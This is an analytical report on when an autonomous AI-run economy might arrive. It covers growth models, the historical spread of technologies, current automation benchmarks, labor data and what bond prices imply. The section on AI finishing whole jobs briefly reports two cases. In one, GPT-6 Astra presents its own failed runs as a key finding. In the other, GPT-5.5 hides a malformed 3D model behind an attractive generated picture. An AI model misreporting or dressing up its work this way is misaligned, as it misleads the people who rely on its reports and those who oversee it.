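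In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus tested whether national statistics showed the changes that should come before explosive growth, such as faster productivity growth and a rising capital share, and concluded that it was not near. Dates projected from such trends can depend heavily on the starting year. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the capital share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, and at that pace would pass half in about 2043. At its average pace since 1950, when it was 35 percent, it would pass half only after 2100.

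### What could speed up the last tasks

Automation can speed up further automation in two ways. AI can do research that improves AI and robots, and robots can build the factories, power plants and chips needed to produce more robots. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes several of these effects. It combines a model of how computing power improves AI, a model of which tasks AI can take over, and a growth model in which investment responds to returns but rapid expansion carries extra costs. More output pays for more computing, which automates more tasks and raises output again. Users can change the assumptions in an online version, so GATE is better for comparing scenarios than for predicting a single date.

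Korinek's latest paper is about AI research. He told Cole that fully automating it might lead to "a really significant growth explosion within as little as three years". If AI replaced a leading company's research staff in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and the other conditions held, the explosion could come by about 2030. This is the earliest date any of these arguments supports, and it requires progress in software to spread very quickly to factories, mines and building sites.

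Research has its own bottlenecks. In the paper that shares its title with his talk, Jones observes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI may soon make those decisions too. Physical experiments are harder to speed up because a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designs it. Bottlenecks don't necessarily prevent an explosion, though. *Bridging Distant Ideas* mentions a 2026 model in which one happens despite them if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually take over every task, even though tasks can't easily replace one another, because machines keep improving quickly at the next task in line.

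### What could slow them down

Energy and land leave plenty of room for growth in principle. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that cities and other built-up land cover only 1.5 percent of the habitable area. But these are limits on the economy's final size, and an investor with a 20-year horizon needs to know how fast anyone can build and connect power stations.

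The historical record on construction is less encouraging. Sustaining explosive growth would require expanding the world's stock of buildings and equipment by about 30 percent a year. China's economy grew around 10 percent a year for long stretches and around 15 percent in single years. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help double that best rate, and perhaps it could, but the world would have to reach the doubled rate every year. Computing power was also scarce when they wrote. They estimated that all the world's hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labor force.

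Cost may also keep people in a task after machines can do most of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that involve looking at things, such as inspecting products. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more, so a firm often saves the most by automating part of a task and paying someone to do the rest. The paper estimates that individual firms could profitably automate only about 11 percent of this work, measured by pay. The share rises sharply if many firms split the cost of one AI service, which is how companies usually buy AI today, so 11 percent is probably too low for the economy as a whole. Even so, people could still do the last part of each task for a long time.

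Jones's first example is self-driving cars, which took more than 20 years to develop after a famous robot race in 2005. The second is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and faster reading makes the rest of their work more valuable. Jones suggests that Uber drivers could fare worse because AI may take over all of their tasks.

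### Which assumptions lead to which date

| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| AI research becomes fully automated (Korinek) | Growth explosion possible within three years |
| All machines improve as fast as computers and can eventually do every task (Jones and Tonetti) | Growth of about 10–13% by 2040; explosion before 2060 |
| AI can do nearly all work (Erdil and Besiroglu) | About even odds of 30% annual growth by 2100 |
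| Machines improve at their pace since 1950 and can eventually do every task (Jones and Tonetti) | Growth of 2.5% by 2075; explosion after 2100 |
| People always keep some essential tasks (Jones and Tonetti) | No lasting explosion; workers eventually receive nearly all income |

An arrival date within two decades requires that AI take over research soon, that machines improve much faster outside computing than they have in the past, that construction keep up, and that the last human tasks be either easy to automate or unimportant. A date near 2100 requires much less, since it follows if the pace of the past 70 years continues and the elasticity is low.

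An autonomous economy could arrive without a growth explosion. In Restrepo's model, output grows only as fast as computing power, and machines could run an economy that grows by 3 percent a year. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore don't predict when the economy will become autonomous, although both developments depend on when machines can do the last essential tasks.

Growth theory puts these possibilities in order but doesn't date them, because the pace of improvement and the difficulty of the last task have to come from outside the model. Watching GDP may not show which possibility is unfolding in time either. In Jones and Tonetti's slow version, the paths to explosive growth and near-stagnation are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

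## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Once machines can do a job, firms and households still have to adopt them, and with earlier technologies this often took decades. In one collection of 265 innovations, most took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 percent adoption to 90 percent. If machines took over the world's work at that pace, starting from 1 percent in 2026, their share would reach half between 2042 and 2057, and 99 percent between 2057 and 2089. AI could spread faster because, unlike a tractor or an electric motor, it can do some of the work needed to adopt it.

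### Electric motors in factories

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive American factory machinery to about 1883. The horsepower figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* imply that electric motors then spread like this:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power |
|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 4.5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
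| 1919 | 55% |
| 1929 | 82% |

Electric light also spread slowly in homes at first. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 percent of homes had it by 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. In 1990, the economist Paul David used this history to explain why computers had raised productivity so little.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned an overhead shaft, and belts connected the shaft to rows of machines. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The large gains came later, when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

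But that usually meant a new factory. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the slow start largely to old plants that still worked well enough that replacing them wasn't worthwhile. Electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914–17, when large regional utilities, by then mostly free of regulation by individual towns, cut their rates. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina, links the delays to power transmission and financial markets.

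Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute the faster growth to the new factories and to a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended. Slow productivity growth in a technology's first decades is therefore weak evidence that the technology will never raise productivity.

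### Tractors and online shopping

American farmers owned more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960, half a century after tractors began to spread. Many historians thought farmers were too slow to switch. One study of the Corn Belt concluded that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that it made sense for farmers to wait before buying tractors. Tractors were still improving, and horses, which need more labor, remained competitive while labor was cheap. Farm wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950, when tractors spread much faster. Their model reproduces the slow adoption without assuming that farmers lacked credit or information. Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*,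 adds that early tractors spread quickly in the few uses they suited, but had to become more versatile before they could spread further.

Wages could affect how quickly AI spreads too. If software displaces many bookkeepers, those who remain may accept lower pay, so employers would save less by replacing them. Automation could therefore slow further automation wherever machines cost nearly as much as people.

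Online shopping has also spread slowly, although customers need only a phone or a computer. FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* shows the online share of American retail sales rising from 1 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in early 2019. The pandemic pushed it from 11.9 to 16.3 percent in one quarter. By spring 2022 it had fallen to 14.2 percent, about where it would have been if it had kept growing as it did in 2018 and 2019. The share was 17.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026), and nearly 18 percent in the third, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

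The software for online shopping was ready long ago, so other factors probably slowed its spread. Shops already stood near most customers, fuel and fresh food are awkward to deliver, and many states restrict carmakers from selling directly to buyers. The figures support Fifth Era's use of retail as a precedent for a slow transition, but the comparison is better for robots than for software, because services such as tax advice don't require delivering physical goods.

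### Delays between countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. The average was 65 years for tractors, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

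These figures measure how long a technology took to arrive in a country, not how long it then took to spread there. A country that got its first tractors 65 years after their invention might have needed another 30 years to replace its horses. The two-year figure for 4G also overstates the speed-up, because it is based on how many people a network covered, whether or not they used it.

Newer technologies have generally arrived sooner, but this pattern is less reliable for physical ones. Fink and colleagues put the lag from the first prototypes at 37 years for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Engineers spent much of that time making the products cheap enough to sell, and robots may need a similar period. Poorer countries used technologies only about half as intensively as rich countries did, though they caught up with or overtook them in mobile networks. A worldwide autonomous economy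 could therefore arrive well after an American one.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up as the technology proves itself, and slows again when only the most reluctant or difficult users are left. The standard description is the logistic curve:

share in year *t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here *m* is the year the share reaches one half, and *k* sets the speed. On this curve the odds, meaning the share that has adopted divided by the share that hasn't, grow by the same percentage every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10 percent adoption and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. Going from 1 percent to 99 percent requires a 9,801-fold increase, which takes about 2.09 times as long (ln 9,801 ÷ ln 81). A technology that takes 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent therefore takes about 63 years to go from 1 to 99.

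If machines did 1 percent of the world's work in 2026, the dates would be:

| Share of work done by machines | If 10% to 90% takes 30 years | If 10% to 90% takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2042 | 2031 |
| 50% | 2057 | 2036 |
| 90% | 2072 | 2041 |
| 99% | 2089 | 2047 |
| 99.9% | 2105 | 2052 |

In the slow case, machines do half the work 32 years before they do 99 percent of it. Two investors who predict an autonomous economy "around 2057" and "around 2089" may therefore have the same forecast, with the first giving the date for half the work and the second the date for 99 percent. Mechigian's end-of-century date for a fully autonomous economy is compatible with machines doing most of the work by the middle of the century. The curve never reaches 100 percent, so it gives no date for an economy that is fully autonomous in the strict sense.

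The starting point makes less difference. If machines already did 3 percent of the work in 2026, the slow curve would reach 99 percent in 2081 instead of 2089. The speed matters much more, and the historical range is wide. Manuelli and Seshadri collect several estimates of the time from 10 to 90 percent, and the horsepower figures for 1904–29 give another, for factory motors:

| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% | Machines do half the work at that pace | Machines do 99% at that pace |
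|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 4–12 | 2030–2039 | 2034–2051 |
| Most of 265 innovations | 15–30 | 2042–2057 | 2057–2089 |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | 2052 | 2078 |
| Electric motors in factories | About 31 | 2058 | 2090 |
| Steam locomotives | 54 | 2082 | 2139 |

A farmer could switch to hybrid corn by buying different seed in the spring, but a railway had to retire expensive locomotives to switch to diesel. The less a use of AI depends on replacing expensive equipment, the more plausible the early dates for it are.

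Early growth can be a poor guide to how fast a technology will spread later, so AI's current growth may not show when a fully autonomous digital economy will arrive. Someone who fitted a curve to the spread of electric motors in factories between 1889 and 1899 would have expected them to supply 90 percent of factory power by about 1917. In 1919 they supplied only 55 percent, because the factories that were easiest to electrify had done so first.

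The logistic curve may level off below 100 percent. If customers or lawmakers permanently reserve a fifth of all work for people, the share done by machines will approach only 80 percent. The curve also fits best when the data record only whether each user has the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. A law firm that asks a chatbot one question a week counts as an adopter, even though machines do hardly any of its work.

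### Whether AI will spread at the speed of institutions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of their argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". *Lab vs. Life* breaks their account of progress into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt.

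In a hospital, the first three steps could take two years: a better model, a product that reads scans, and a contract to buy it. The fourth step might take ten, because the hospital has to decide who is responsible for a missed tumor, insurers have to agree to pay for scans read without a doctor, and patients have to accept it. Faster laboratory research does little to shorten that step. Narayanan told O'Reilly that the speed of adoption depends on how quickly human behavior can change.

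Prospect gives the example of the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. The example shows that an organization can use a lot of AI without handing over whole jobs. It is weaker evidence that institutions are slow to change, because the clinic adopted AI eagerly.

Investors can't get a date from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in which "decades" could mean two or seven. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes the core of the argument as an account of how AI affects society rather than a forecast of particular effects, and calls it "a very weak claim".

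Scott Alexander, who writes for the AI Futures Project, replied that AI is already spreading unusually fast. A year later, *AI is not normal technology* makes many of the same points with newer evidence. The WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the telegraph, which took decades to spread around the world, with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in a month. Fink and colleagues estimate that the internet reached countries an average of six years after its invention. ChatGPT needed no new cables or devices because its users already had phones and computers, just as a firm that wants AI to draft contracts already has the files and the internet connection.

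But user numbers don't show how much work AI has taken over. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog distinguished between using AI and letting it run a process, and pointed out that he still has to sign documents in pen and fax them four decades after the recipients began using email. Alexander's evidence is good reason to expect that nearly every office will soon use AI. It is much weaker evidence about when offices will stop needing people, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends mainly on that later change.

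### Laws that require a person

Some laws require a human being to take responsibility for a piece of work, no matter how well a machine does it:

- **Lawsuits.** Rule 11 of the American Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every court filing personally, or the party to sign it if they have no lawyer. Whoever signs certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the claims have support.
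- **Audits.** The European Union's Audit Directive requires a statutory auditor, who must be an approved person, to sign the audit report, even when a firm does the audit.
- **Driving.** Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but a person must supervise them remotely and be able to switch them off.

The more checking these rules require, the more work they protect. Suppose AI drafts all of a lawyer's filings and she works 1,800 hours a year. She can sign 1,800 filings if a court considers an hour's review of each reasonable, or 10,800 if ten minutes is enough. Rule 11 also lets people represent themselves, so someone with good legal software could do without the lawyer but would still have to sign the filings.

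Rules like these prevent full autonomy for as long as they last, but machines can still do 99 percent of the work. The rules may last a long time because they become cheap to follow. Companies have a strong reason to lobby against a required signature that adds $20,000 to a $50,000 audit, but hardly any will bother once it adds only $200.

Lawmakers sometimes relax rules that block a valuable product. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment that took effect in 2022 allows an automated driving system to satisfy the requirement if the system complies with national law. Germany had passed its own law a year earlier, hoping to take the lead in driverless vehicles. Competition between countries probably sped up this change. The German law still requires a person to supervise the vehicle remotely.

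That pressure is weaker for audits and lawsuits. Courts decide who may file papers, so a foreign rival can't win clients by leaving out the human signature. A company could move to a country that accepts audits signed by software, but its lenders might trust its accounts less and charge more interest. Competition can preserve the signature rule where customers want a person to hold responsible.

### A technology that helps to install itself

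Historical comparisons help identify what can delay adoption: old equipment, the cost of the new technology, the redesign of work, skills, finance and law. They are less reliable for estimating how long the delay will last, because no earlier technology could do the work needed to adopt it. An electric motor couldn't design a single-story factory, and a tractor couldn't teach a farmer to drive it. AI, by contrast, can rewrite a firm's old software, document how its staff handle a claim, and train the remaining staff.

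Suppose an insurer would normally need ten years to hand its claims over to software: five to redesign the work and its computer systems, two to retrain staff, and three to get regulatory approval and wait for existing contracts to end. If AI does the redesign and retraining in a tenth of the time, the total falls to 3.7 years, and even if AI did both instantly, it would still be three. Institutions would then account for most of the delay, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the delay would be much shorter than the historical record suggests.

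New firms can avoid more of the delay. American manufacturers got the most from electricity when they built new plants, and a new insurer can design its work around AI from the start without waiting for a building to wear out. Subscription software also gives firms less reason than farmers had to wait for a better version. A farmer who bought a tractor in 1920 still had the old one when a better model came out, whereas a firm can usually switch to next year's AI model without buying new machinery.

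Physical work benefits less, because someone still has to build the robots. Automation will also start at different times in different kinds of work. If AI does 1 percent of bookkeeping in 2026 and its share takes ten years to grow from 10 to 90 percent, it will do 99 percent by 2047. If robots don't do 1 percent of the care of frail patients until 2046, they won't do 99 percent until 2067, even if their share grows just as fast.

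## How much of the economy autonomous systems run today

In late 2026, AI helps with much of the economy's work but finishes very little of it alone. The best system tested on a set of real freelance projects completed 15.8 percent of them well enough for a client to accept, up from 2.5 percent when the test launched in October 2025. There are still few robots compared with manual workers. Employers in some fields are hiring fewer people, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

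### AI that helps a worker

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53 percent of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on who is surveyed. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work, summarizes two surveys. In the World Bank's enterprise survey for 2025–26, 42.7 percent of American firms and 23.4 percent of formal Indian firms used some form of AI. In an international survey of executives, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 78 percent of firms used AI. These figures can include firms where one employee uses a chatbot to edit emails.

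The executives also estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker over the past three years, or about 0.6 percent in total. At a firm that produces $150,000 per employee, that is worth $900 a year. American respondents expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year, so many firms seem to be paying for gains they have yet to see. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds a similar pattern in company accounts: revenue per worker has risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500.

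### AI that finishes a whole job

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do paid work from start to finish. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 projects, including a ring design, an animated advertisement and a set of floor plans. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the mean was 28.9 hours and $633.

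Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an AI system the client's brief and files for each project. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 percent, or six projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best system today would probably score higher.

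Part of the increase came from a more generous test. At launch, a system could spend up to $30 on each project. The limit is now $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent critiques the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The new score better reflects what a determined client could get, but comparing it with the 2025 score exaggerates how much the models themselves improved.

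A 15.8 percent success rate doesn't save a client much. If she has AI attempt every project and hires a professional whenever it fails, she saves about $100 per project in professional fees on average, assuming AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. She comes out ahead only if the AI attempt and the time she spends checking it cost less than that in total, and Fable 5's attempt alone can cost up to $150.

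People can't yet leave the checking of AI work to AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human evaluators on older models. But it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, while people put it at 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator. To catch the problem, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, which AI still does poorly.

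The index leaves out tutoring and other work that involves talking to clients, which may be harder for AI, and back-end programming, which is probably easier. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

Epoch AI has tried AI on its own staff's work, where a system has to find out for itself what the job requires. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, and Epoch would hand over a task only at 100 percent. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at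 real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest, and found that none met the standard for employees.

But Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that work. If researchers keep dropping tasks AI has mastered, AI will keep appearing unable to do the job on this test, no matter how much of the job it has taken over.

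AI's skills seem to improve gradually across many kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks and found little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow areas. Firms may still hand over work abruptly once AI can meet every requirement, because even a report that meets 95 percent of them needs someone to fix it.

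### How much people let AI do alone

Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models as augmentation, in which the user and the AI work on a task together, or automation, in which the user hands the task over. In November 2025, 52 percent of conversations on Claude.ai were augmentation and 45 percent were automation, according to The Decoder. Automation had been ahead three months earlier. Automation is more common among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*.

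People also delegate more in some products than in others. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) used a classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, a tool built for longer independent work, scored on average 0.37 points higher than those in the company's chat and office products. When users wanted a blog post, the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Those Claude Code users may still have read the post before publishing it.

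People stay more involved when the work is more valuable. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had about 1.5 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that, in the visual tasks they studied, most of a firm's savings would come from automating part of a task.

Anthropic may be among the most automated workplaces. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, or about 86 percent of the total hours. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, and the agents depended heavily on people. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking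 for my attention’*, reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions there came from agents waiting for a person.

This is a small example of the bottleneck in growth theory. More agents would add little to the company's output until its employees could supervise them with less attention, and many employees are now building tools to make that possible.

### AI that buys and sells

For years, programs have traded shares and bid for advertising space within limits that people set. An autonomous economy would require agents that also work out what a firm or household needs, choose a supplier and pay.

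Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested whether AI agents could trade on people's behalf. Each participant told Claude what they wanted to sell, at what price, and how to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled with one another in a workplace chat program and closed deals. People still chose the goals, supplied the goods and met to exchange them. The experiment shows that agents can trade, but it did not measure how much they trade in ordinary business.

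To estimate how much of the economy autonomous systems run, it would be better to measure the value of goods and services that agents buy from independent sellers without a person approving each purchase than to count the payments agents make. A developer testing a system can have two programs pass one cent back and forth 10,000 times a day, and a speculator's agents can swap digital tokens around the clock.

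Counting agents is also a poor way to measure how much of the economy they run. Stewart reports Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models, but that estimate doesn't measure how many would have useful work to do.

### Machines in physical work

The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use worldwide at the end of 2024. That is fewer than the 7 million American jobs for laborers and movers alone. Well over a billion people work in farming, construction and manufacturing, more than 200 for each robot. Some robots do the work of several people, but most are fixed arms that repeat a few movements and couldn't pick fruit or repair a roof.

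Factories installed about 542,000 robots in 2024, and the annual number had barely changed since 2021. If installations grew by 20 percent a year after 2024 and no robot ever wore out, the world would have about 100 million robots in 2043, or fewer than one for every ten of today's manual workers.

Driverless taxis have grown much faster from a smaller base. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. Uber's drivers and couriers completed about 11 billion trips in 2024, so even ten times as many Waymo rides would equal only slightly more than 1 percent of that number.

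### Signs in the labor market

A firm that needs fewer people can leave vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing anyone, so AI's effects should appear in hiring before layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic sells Claude and chose to study its own customers, so these companies are probably further along in using AI than most.

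National figures show a similar pattern. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued (reported by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organizations attribute the gap to people who were never hired and name AI as a possible cause.

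The timing suggests that AI isn't the only cause. In April 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and couldn't do much office work unaided. Employers also had other reasons to stop hiring, since they had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates had just risen sharply. Even if AI caused the entire gap of 1.5 million jobs, that is less than 1 percent of the American labor force.

Research on particular groups of workers is also mixed. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that American companies that adopted AI cut hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, but that effects in Denmark were below 1 percent. On freelance platforms, demand for writing, translation and similar skills fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for AI-related work rose. More recently, OpenAI's study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, found that AI-related projects had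 larger budgets and involved more hours. Freelance markets probably react first because a client can stop buying translations without dismissing anyone.

In the survey Orrell describes, executives reported almost no net change in employment over the past three years, although more than 40 percent of firms expected AI to raise or lower it. The near-zero net figure could therefore reflect losses at some firms offset by gains at others.

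Layoff announcements are harder to interpret. The consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That count may include companies that blamed AI to avoid admitting weak sales, and it may miss companies that replaced people with AI without saying so.

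Workers' share of income is also unusually low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year in many decades in which workers received less than half.

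The income shift, in which most income goes to the owners of capital, hasn't happened. The other 50.4 percent includes profit, but also what self-employed people earn, taxes on production, and the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and equipment. Jones and Tonetti, who measure capital's share differently, put it at 42 percent in 2023, and most of its rise since 2000 came before generative AI.

### What a small share and fast growth can show

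Nobody has measured the share of all work that AI does unaided, but 1 percent seems a reasonable rough figure for 2026. The executives' estimate of 0.6 percent more output per worker suggests a similar share, although it includes work that people did with AI's help and leaves out saved time that employees didn't put to use.

The small share of work that autonomous systems do today is weak evidence that a fully autonomous economy will arrive late. If their share follows a logistic curve, machines that do 1 percent of the work in 2026 could do half of it by 2036 or by 2057, depending on how fast they spread, and the two paths look almost the same in 2026.

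Fast growth from a tiny base is equally weak evidence for an early date. The Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than eight months, but it started from only six successful projects out of 240. If those 240 projects are treated as a random sample, a system with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 5 percent could have completed six by chance. The real increase could have been as little as threefold or more than fifteenfold.

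The dates also depend on how much of the increase came from the more generous test. If the index followed a logistic curve, it would reach these levels:

| Assumption | 50% of projects | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It continues at its pace since launch | Early 2027 | Autumn 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| Half of that pace came from the new test setup | Summer 2027 | Early 2029 | Autumn 2030 |

Neither row is a forecast. The curve could flatten if the remaining projects are harder, as happened with electric motors once the easiest factories had switched. The Center for AI Safety found that longer projects were no harder for AI than short ones. For example, AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet it can't reliably transcribe a piece of music. Forecasts based on METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they may not apply to this wider range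 of work.

Even a score of 99 percent would cover only self-contained projects done at a computer. It would come close to showing that autonomous systems can do such work, but it would not show that clients had stopped hiring people for it.

### Four series to watch

Four measurements would do most to show which path the economy is on:

| Series | Evidence for an early date | Evidence for a late date |
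|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, judged by people | Passes 50% in 2027 | Levels off well below 50% |
| Revenue per worker outside the largest technology companies | Rises much faster than prices | Stays flat while AI's test scores rise |
| Value of purchases that agents make without approval | Grows quickly in ordinary trade | Consists mostly of tests and speculation |
| Robots installed each year | Doubles every two or three years | Stays near 500,000 |

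These series are more useful together than any one is alone. If the index passes 50 percent and revenue per worker stays flat, firms and laws are causing the delay, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If both rise while robot installations stay flat, software may come to run most office work decades before machines do most of the world's work. Revenue per worker can also rise because a firm outsources work, so investors should compare it with hiring in the same industries.

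The labor share is less useful as an early signal because, in growth models with bottlenecks, it can keep rising until machines can do the last task. A stable labor share in 2030 would therefore be compatible with a fully autonomous digital economy arriving either early or late.

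## What bond and share prices imply about the date

People who expect the economy to be transformed by 2050 can already trade bonds that mature after that, so bond prices might reflect their expectations before output or employment changes. Today's prices give little support to forecasts of explosive, widely shared growth within ten years. They can't show when an autonomous economy would arrive, partly because economists disagree about whether the prospect of one should raise or lower interest rates. Share prices suggest that investors expect profits to grow quickly, but they don't indicate a clear date either.

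### Why the prospect of AI might raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates should rise well before transformative AI arrives. Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has less reason to save today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. When many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge a higher rate. In its simplest form, the relationship is:

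real interest rate = ρ + g/σ + δ

Here ρ is impatience, the return people want for waiting a year even if they will be no richer, and g is the yearly growth of their spending. Their willingness to shift spending from one year to another is σ. When σ is high, a small reward is enough to make them wait. The yearly risk of human extinction, δ, raises the interest rate because lenders might not live to be repaid.

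If impatience is 1 percent, σ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent. The result is sensitive to σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. Over that range, growth of 10 percent could mean a rate from 6 to 51 percent, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of interest rates than to their level.

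The yield on a long-term bond is roughly the average of the yearly rates over its life. If everyone knew that growth would jump from 2 to 10 percent in 20 years, a 30-year bond would have to match 20 years at 3 percent and ten years at 11 percent, or about 5.7 percent on average. Other dates give other yields:

| Growth jumps from 2% to 10% after | Yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 9.7% |
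| 10 years | 8.3% |
| 20 years | 5.7% |
| 25 years | 4.3% |
| 30 years or more | 3.0% |

A 30-year bond bought today makes its last payment in 2056, so its yield would be the same whether growth jumped in 2070 or 2100. A 50-year bond, which Britain has sold in inflation-protected form, would distinguish the two dates slightly better, yielding about 4 percent if the jump came in 2070 and 3 percent if it came in 2100.

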